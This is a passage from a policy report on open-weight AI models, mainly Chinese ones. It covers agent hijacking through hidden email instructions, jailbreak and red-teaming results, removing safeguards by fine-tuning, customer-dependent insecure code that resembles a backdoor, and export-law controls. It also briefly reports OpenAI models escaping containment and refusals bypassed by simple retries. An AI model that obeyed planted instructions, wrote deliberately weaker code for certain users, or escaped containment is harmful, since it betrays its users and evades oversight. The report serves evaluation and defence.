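Even that estimate holds only if real backdoors resemble those in the scanner's trials. Researchers usually plant the backdoors for such trials themselves, and a skilled attacker might use a different method. The developer can offer better evidence, such as records of where the training data came from, how the data was filtered and who could change it. But outsiders have to trust those records unless the developer lets an independent auditor check them.

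### Hijacking of AI agents

An attacker can exploit a model that has no backdoor if the model obeys instructions from strangers. Many organisations use models as agents, which read emails, open documents and operate other software. In agent hijacking, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a line in an email telling it to forward the user's passwords. The model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from the attacker's, since both reach it as text.

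The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published comparisons of Chinese and American models on this weakness. In September 2025, it reported results from 19 sets of tests on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

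Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had done much better by July 2026. CAISI tested it in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. It set four malicious goals and tried to achieve each one through each of the three types of text. For each combination of goal and text type, it picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and tested it on new scenarios. None of the selected attacks worked on GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

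CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious goal and one kind of text, but it was closer to what a determined attacker would do. CAISI had seen the same problem with fixed lists of attacks in an earlier experiment. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks designed for it succeeded far more often than the known ones.

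CAISI has not tested every Chinese model for the same things, and three of the five evaluations below did not cover hijacking.

| Models | Published | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political slant | R1-0528 12 times likelier to be hijacked than leading US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, political slant | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
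| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost | About 8 months behind leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards | Never hijacked by public attacks |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Cyber capability | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; best US models reached 28.5 |

The Kimi K3 assessment covers what an attacker could do with the model, not whether the model would leak the emails of an agency that uses it. NIST explained that the testers ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

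CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others, so the choice of model still matters. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

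Since any model can fail, an adopter should also limit the damage that a hijacked agent could do. For example, it can deny the agent access to passwords or require a person to approve every outgoing payment. Only the adopter can test the finished system, because the developer does not know which tools and documents the agent will have. A small ministry may need outside help with these tests. In the United States, NIST announced that CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to evaluate models during procurement.

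### Criticism of the CAISI evaluations

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The White House had told CAISI in its AI plan to look for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in Chinese models. Winsome Marketing argued on its blog that such a mandate predetermined the conclusion, though it accepted that the security weaknesses appeared genuine. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 is evidence against the idea that it decides its findings in advance, because the report describes a Chinese model as probably more robust against hijacking than its open-weight rivals.

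Other critics objected to the choice of tests. After the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, commenters in a popular online discussion called it a "hit piece", according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). They complained that CAISI had used non-public tests, which developers of open models cannot prepare for. CAISI (2026) stated that it had committed to its tests beforehand and had not picked them for their results. This answers the charge of selective reporting, but outsiders still cannot check the secret tests. Secrecy is useful because a developer can train a model on published questions, and its score then no longer measures ability. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American leaders on the tests DeepSeek chose and about eight months behind on CAISI's.

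The security comparisons have a different weakness. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American closed models with their developers' filters but tested the Chinese models without any added filters. CAISI explained that this matches how people would use each one. The comparison is therefore fair for an agency choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on its own servers. However, it does not show that the Chinese weights themselves are less secure, and an agency could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

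### Insecure code

Many adopters use models to write software, and a model can introduce a security hole into a program that otherwise works. This happens with models from every country. The security company Veracode followed more than 100 models for a year and found that only 56% of their code passed its security tests (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). In another study, Ilya Kabanov gave four American models 200 coding tasks. The newest models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, but their code both worked and avoided the security flaw being tested in only 24% to 36% of them (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Checkmarx, which sells software security products, paid for the study but did not design the tests.

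In May 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen (2026) also tested whether Chinese models write worse code for particular customers. It ran more than 2,800 trials with four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, keeping the coding task the same and changing only the description of the customer, for example to a US federal agency (Booz Allen, *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix*). Three of the four Chinese models produced significantly more vulnerable code for US government users. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, the increase was about 130%, according to a summary in SimIS's *What's in America's Code*.

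The Israeli-founded company Hirundo found a much smaller effect in the same model. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reported that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write an app that could be hacked when Hirundo requested it for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. According to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps written for the American contractor and 59% of those written for the Chinese contractor. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the difference disappeared. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so it has an interest in the result.

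If the effect is real, the customer's name works much like the trigger of a backdoor. But neither company showed that Alibaba created the effect on purpose. A model that has learned to treat some subjects as politically sensitive might write worse code about them as a side effect, and Hirundo's repair is consistent with that explanation. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the two companies measured different things and got very different figures. For most adopters, the 59% rate for the favoured customer matters more than the 11-percentage-point gap, because it means they have to check the code from such a model whoever the customer is.

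The security of the code a model writes also depends on where and how the adopter uses the model. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) shows that coding agents write vulnerable code more often when the existing code in a project is insecure. When asked to explain their choices, the agents attributed them to other code in the project in 76.5% of cases. The language of the prompt can matter too. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026), an automatic checker gave more warnings about DeepSeek's code when the prompts were in Chinese, Hindi or Spanish than when they were in English. Some of these warnings concern style, so they are only a rough sign of insecurity, but the Indonesian or Thai government has reason to repeat English-language tests in its own language.

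### Political slant

A ministry might also worry that a model will repeat a foreign government's views to its citizens. In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of the slant that Chinese-speaking users in Singapore or Malaysia might encounter.

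CAISI measured agreement with only one government's talking points, so its results cannot show whether American models favour American positions. Slant can also involve values as well as official narratives. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares models' answers to values surveys with those of Chinese and American participants, and concludes that American values persist in Chinese models. An adopter can write its own sensitive questions, on disputed borders for instance, and put them to the model in every language its users speak.

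### The weights and the developer's own service

The weights of a model such as DeepSeek or Kimi carry different risks from its developer's app or cloud service, though people often discuss the security of both as if they were the same thing. Anyone who uses the app sends their questions and documents to the developer's servers. The developer may store them, and the authorities of the country where the servers are may be able to demand them, which no test of the weights can rule out.

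An organisation that runs a model's weights on its own servers does not send its data to the developer, because weights are numbers and cannot transmit data. *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines in July 2026 to deal with the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face therefore did not have to pass details of the attack to the model's developer.

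Data can still escape in other ways, such as through a malicious loading program or a hijacked agent that can send email. An organisation that hosts a model also gives up the filters and monitoring that the developer may provide with its own service. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that tests of the developers' services might give different results, especially on security. Its findings therefore apply most directly to organisations that host the models themselves. An organisation that pays another company to host the model must trust that company with its data, and should ask which version of the model the company runs.

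### SEA-LION from Alibaba to the user

For AI Singapore's SEA-LION models, different organisations are responsible for these checks. The programme switched its flagship from Meta's models to Alibaba's in November 2025. For version 4, Alibaba Cloud gave technical support, and AI Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the model, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Version 4.5 followed in May 2026. Suppose a government agency wants to use it for a public chatbot.

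The agency first has to establish which SEA-LION model it means, because the name covers models built on different base models. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced that version 4.5 alone came in one edition built on Qwen and another built on Google's Gemma. The Qwen edition has 27 billion weights.

Then the agency has to get the right files. AI Singapore publishes them from its own account on Hugging Face, and its loading instructions do not use the risky trust_remote_code setting. But copies exist elsewhere, including one that the hosting company Featherless offers from an account called "scalejade" (*Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, 2026). This copy is compressed and handles up to 32,000 tokens at a time, although the description beside it gives 262,000. Nothing suggests that it is malicious, but the agency could not verify it against a hash from AI Singapore, because compression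 changes the files.

AI Singapore documents the model's origin better than many developers do. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the description it published with the files, names the parent model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the dataset used. It also explains that AI Singapore trained the model by distillation from a larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and by merging, which combines the weights of several models. The agency therefore has to consider at least two Alibaba models as possible sources of unwanted behaviour. Only part of the dataset is public, so the agency cannot inspect everything that AI Singapore used, and it can inspect even less of what Alibaba used.

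The agency starts with very little evidence about the model's behaviour. AI Singapore tested the model's language skills, conversation and ability to follow instructions. It says that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that it did not test the model against adversarial prompting, including jailbreaks, and it advises users to do their own safety training. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 or Kimi do not help, because those are different models from other companies. The agency would have to test for hijacking and slant itself, or pay someone to do it.

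| Check | Alibaba | AI Singapore | The agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the files genuine? | Can sign the Qwen files | Can verify the Qwen files and sign its own | Can verify AI Singapore's files and load them on an isolated machine |
| Where does the model come from? | Can confirm the versions of Qwen | Can record every model and dataset it used | Can compare the weights with the stated parent |
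| Was the training data clean? | Can inspect Qwen's data | Can inspect only the data it added | Can inspect only the published part |
| Is there a backdoor? | Can scan the Qwen models | Can scan before and after its own training | Can scan the final model and watch for odd behaviour |
| Can outsiders hijack it? | Can test Qwen | Can test SEA-LION | Can test the whole chatbot and limit its access |
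| Is it politically slanted? | Can test Qwen | Can test in seven regional languages | Can test with questions from its own country |
| Does data leave the agency? | Controls this only in its own cloud | Has no control after the download | Controls this on its own servers |

The agency can act at every stage, but nothing obliges Alibaba or AI Singapore to do their part. AI Singapore released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it for free, and disclaimed liability for any damage. If Alibaba found poisoned data in Qwen3.6 a year later, the agency would depend on Alibaba to announce it and on AI Singapore to train a replacement. An agency that wants a firmer commitment has to negotiate a contract with one of them or with a company that will maintain the model for it.

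## Whether misuse can be prevented once a model is public

An adopter's checks protect the adopter but don't stop anyone else from downloading the same model to break into computers or get help with a weapon. A developer can make such misuse harder before it publishes the weights, but nobody has found a reliable way to prevent it afterwards. The problem became more pressing in 2026, when open-weight models gained serious hacking skills.

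### Protections that end at release

Besides closing accounts, the developer of a closed model can filter every request and answer and ask customers to identify themselves. It can also withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not take back any of the copies.

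These protections work only while requests pass through the developer's computers. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, which helps honest users, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can switch the filter off.

A model released with open weights keeps its training to refuse harmful requests. However, this training leaves most of the model's underlying knowledge in place, and further training can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

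Some models need no modification. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by simply trying again, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### Testing a modified version before release

A developer that expects strangers to modify its model can modify it first and measure the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to almost 0% with little loss of ability. They also trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity,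 on hacking challenges.

On OpenAI's own scale of dangerous abilities, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed its closed model o3 below that level, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 for comparison. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity it did no better than o3, and neither model completed a simulated network attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field.

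OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model had already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models the same extra training, so those models' true abilities were probably higher than their scores. They concluded that the added risk was small, but warned against relying on this argument alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added very little.

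A test like this shows only what one team managed to get the model to do. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools, and they acknowledged that a real attacker might do better. Better tools can also make a published model more capable years later, without any change to its weights.

Few developers had copied the method by 2026. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls for evaluators to describe more precisely which attackers they have in mind. A model that is safe against a criminal with a million dollars may not be safe against a state intelligence service.

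### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about a set of biology topics related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

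O'Brien and colleagues first searched the training data for terms on a blocklist. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. In the strictest version, they removed all the others. In a looser version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

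The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on the stricter of two tests of the biology that filtering was meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with earlier protections, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

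The attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. The harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. But this obstacle would largely disappear if somebody published a dangerous dataset.

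A filtered model can also use dangerous information it never learned if it has access to that information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant passages. An agent with a search engine could find such passages itself, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could too, so the model might add little. They also tried a second protection, which disrupts the model's processing of the unwanted topics. It helped when passages were supplied, but no combination of protections held when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passages.

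In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models were about as weak in medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is encouraging because the models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and not very capable.

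OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biology text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still matched o4-mini in biology, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving those datasets. Casper and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how a developer filters the data. They cannot make precise comparisons because developers rarely publish how much they removed.

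Filtering is also much harder to apply to hacking than to biological weapons, because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software. Casper and colleagues leave open whether a developer can remove the attackers' use without the defenders'. Developers also have a commercial reason not to try. Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

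### Training models to resist modification

Other researchers have tried to train models so that their safeguards survive later fine-tuning. Papers on these methods often report that the safeguards resist thousands of steps of training meant to remove them. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same kinds of defences, even the best failed after several hundred steps. An attacker may need only a few minutes and some tens of dollars to break even a defence that lasts for thousands of steps.

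*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering to compare the defences fairly. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more detailed and convincing answers. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

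Five of the 21 models had special defences. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% without the defence. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without making the model much less useful. Some worked better against a deliberately weakened attack. After careful tuning, one defence cut the harmfulness score of a small Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might stop a casual user but not a skilled one.

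Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but Hossain and colleagues also tried two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, and found them just as easy to modify. They studied only defences based on refusal, so their results are not evidence against data filtering. Casper co-wrote *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance* and led the review, so the three works are not fully independent.

Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. AI Singapore could accidentally weaken Qwen's safeguards this way when it adapts the model, and Alibaba's own tests would not reveal it.

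### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give a small group access first, watch how they use the model, and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues describe several technical ways to limit access. The developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing part. It could tie the model to particular hardware, but that hardware has to be specialised. It could also publish the model in encrypted form, but current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion. Users could not run the full model independently under any of these arrangements, so the model would not yet be open-weight.

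Z.ai used a simpler delay for GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026 but at first made available only to selected security partners. It planned to publish the weights two weeks after the announcement but released them on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

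A short delay gives partners time to find some flaws in the model or in their own software, but eleven days is too short to repair much. The delay also did not make the published model harder to misuse. Z.ai described three protections for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. The first two work on Z.ai's own service, but people who run the weights elsewhere can leave them out. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their most capable hacking models and require organisations to register before using them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains.

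### What open-weight models could do in 2026

The best evidence about misuse concerns hacking. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four to seven months, and CAISI's tests supported the lower end of that range. One of AISI's longer exercises was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

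Open-weight models also cost less to run. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. A low price helps attackers try many targets, and equally helps small companies check their own systems.

GLM-5.3 was considerably stronger. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did worse than both at building working attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help. It also found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

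Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the non-profit SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the previous version, GLM-5.2. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (research that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It was only a few months behind leading closed models on those tasks.

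It is less clear whether the biology results mean that open-weight models could help someone make a weapon. Making one also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a model's good score on written questions does not show that it can provide that skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes the evidence as limited and mixed. In an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, people who had GPT-4 and internet access did at most slightly better than people who had only the internet, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without AI.

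These experiments are reassuring about older models, but the open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. In July 2025, OpenAI treated a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology as a precaution, without proof that it could help a novice. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by less than a year, as they do in other fields, some may since have reached a similar level.

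### How much time the lag gives defenders

The delay between closed models and comparable open-weight ones gives defenders time to repair their systems. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3, which has the same kind of ability, became available to everyone about 20 weeks after the announcement.

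Suppose one of those flaws is in a program that a hospital uses. The program's maker needs ten weeks to write, test and publish a fix, and the hospital needs another four to install it safely. These made-up times add up to 14 of the 20 weeks, so somebody has to find the flaw within the first six. If they find it in week ten, the hospital will not be safe until week 24, and attackers with GLM-5.3 will have four weeks to exploit it.

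The same calculation with AISI's estimates of the lag shows how much depends on a few months:

| Lag | Weeks | Time left to find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months (longest estimate for 2025) | 43 | 29 weeks |
| 7 months (longest estimate, July 2026) | 30 | 16 weeks |
| 6 months (shortest estimate for 2025) | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 4 months (shortest estimate, July 2026) | 17 | 3 weeks |

When the lag falls from six months to four, it shrinks by about a third, but the time left to find the flaw falls by three quarters because repairs take as long as before. Defenders can therefore gain as much from faster repairs as from a longer lag.

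The hospital's position may be worse than the example suggests. Only organisations with access to the closed model can start searching in the first week. The four weeks of installation are dangerous too, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox demonstrated. But the hospital's software supplier can also use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. Z.ai released a software-scanning service alongside the model, and *WIRED* described GLM-5.3 as a potential gift to companies that want a cheaper way to find hidden bugs (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)).

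In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Four of its five members (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) also belong to APEC. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep the abilities behind such attacks out of the wrong hands.

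### The argument over releasing capable models

Supporters of open models often argue first that openness distributes power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers this the clearest argument for openness. She argues that open models keep a few companies from controlling an important technology and let society treat it as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Seger supports openness but also works on its dangers, as a co-author of the review by Casper and colleagues.

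Users of open-weight models also depend less on a single supplier. The developer of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it, while an agency with its own copy of the weights can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. Several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, so it would profit from wider use, just as Anthropic profits when customers pay for closed models.

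Open weights also help safety researchers, because outsiders can examine how a model works internally, which they usually cannot do through a company's service. After DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers used it to study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Some experts compare this with open-source software, where anyone can look for a flaw and propose a repair. The comparison is limited because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can read and correct a faulty line of code.

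The case against release applies only to models above some level of dangerous ability. AISI, which uses open-weight models in its own research, calls publishing a highly cyber-capable one a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a more cautious approach than Huang does. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, but OpenAI has also published open-weight ones, and AISI sells neither kind.

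One objection to withholding a dangerous model is that doing so achieves little if a similar model is already public. Uren takes this objection furthest, arguing that the debate over Mythos is moot. It has some force for hacking skills at the level of GLM-5.3, because nobody can withdraw the copies. The objection is weaker for more dangerous abilities that only closed models have. Each month of delay gives defenders another month to make repairs, which can be worthwhile even if the abilities eventually spread.

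Both sides could accept a rule that applies only above a certain threshold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the question of whether some open-weight models should meet special requirements. Governments would have to agree on the threshold and how to measure it. They would also need to cooperate, because a model published in one country is soon available in all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls managing these risks an "area of mutual interest". A government acting alone has few options after publication. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at particular points in the supply chain.

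### Which parts of the clause a developer can meet

At Chengdu, the ministers asked for assurance "through development and deployment". A developer can provide this fairly well during development. It can record and filter its training data, test a modified version of the model, let outsiders repeat the tests, and decide not to publish a model that fails. Because users can remove the safeguards, the most useful evidence is that the model could not do serious harm even without them. OpenAI made this kind of case for gpt-oss. A developer could not easily do the same for a model that builds complete cyberattacks by itself.

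During deployment, a developer can monitor its own service, warn the public about faults and publish corrected versions. It cannot see or control what happens on other people's machines. An agency that runs the model can provide assurance for its own system, but nobody can guarantee that every other copy will keep its safeguards, receive corrections or stay out of the hands of criminals. An operator can therefore meet the clause if a government applies it to a particular chatbot or office system, but nobody can meet it for every copy of a public model.

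## How the United States promotes open models and restricts AI

The Trump administration encourages American companies to publish open-weight models and has left such models out of its scheme for checking dangerous AI before release. It controls closed models more tightly, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them. Members of Congress and some federal agencies also want to limit the use of Chinese open-weight models.

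The scheme for closed models is partly secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and wrote that outsiders still did not know in October which models it covers, who has seen its terms, or whether a participating company may still share a model with foreign governments. The last point matters to other APEC economies because a government that cannot test an American model before release has to rely on evidence from the developer or from American officials.

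### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, exactly a year before the ministers met in Chengdu, President Donald Trump launched a set of policies to keep the United States ahead in AI. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) explained why the administration supports open-source and open-weight models. Start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier, and companies and agencies can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside developer. Academics often need the weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The administration also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become global standards, and it wanted the leading ones to be American.

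This support was unexpected, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

The measures were modest. The government would help start-ups and academics get computing power, partly by encouraging a market where they could buy it without signing long contracts. An agency of the Commerce Department would promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. The administration let each developer decide whether to publish its model's weights. Its proposals for open models did not include money to train a large one or a security test for such a model.

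Another passage of the plan, on "AI Assurance", calls promoting secure "AI development and deployment" a core activity of government. The ministers used similar words in the open-source clause, so the American delegation in Chengdu could accept it without departing from its own policy. However, the passage concerns AI that the government itself relies on, and proposes only work on the Defense Department's own guidance and a standard for the intelligence agencies.

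The plan also set up the export programme that Kratsios promoted in Incheon. Groups of companies propose packages of American chips, models, software and standards to the Commerce Department. If it selects a package, bodies such as the Export-Import Bank help arrange sales that meet American security requirements. The aim is to keep allies from depending on a rival's technology. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticised the approach in its title but described American open-source AI as a possible opportunity for middle powers such as Britain.

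In November 2026, sixteen months later, two House committee chairmen concluded that the plan had not produced American open-weight models that could compete with the Chinese ones on both price and quality. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter is only one service, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo after the chairmen finished their work, so the American position may be a little better than these findings suggest.

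### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump responded to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He justified his approach by arguing that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new national security questions, and that burdensome regulation would hold back the American industry.

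Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate to find and fix software flaws.

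The order rules out its use to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one through the order anyway. He would have needed an existing law, which the order does not cite, or a new law from Congress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department turned to export law.

### How export law can act as a licence

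Export law usually applies to goods, software and technical information that a company sends abroad. It can also give the government control over who uses a model inside the United States, in four steps:

1. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes privately to one company and informs it that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS does not have to publish a general rule first.
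2. The regulations treat some transfers within the country as exports. If a company in Texas releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in the next room, this counts as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export".
3. BIS treats the use of a model as a release of its technology. The company then needs a licence for every foreign user, wherever that person is.
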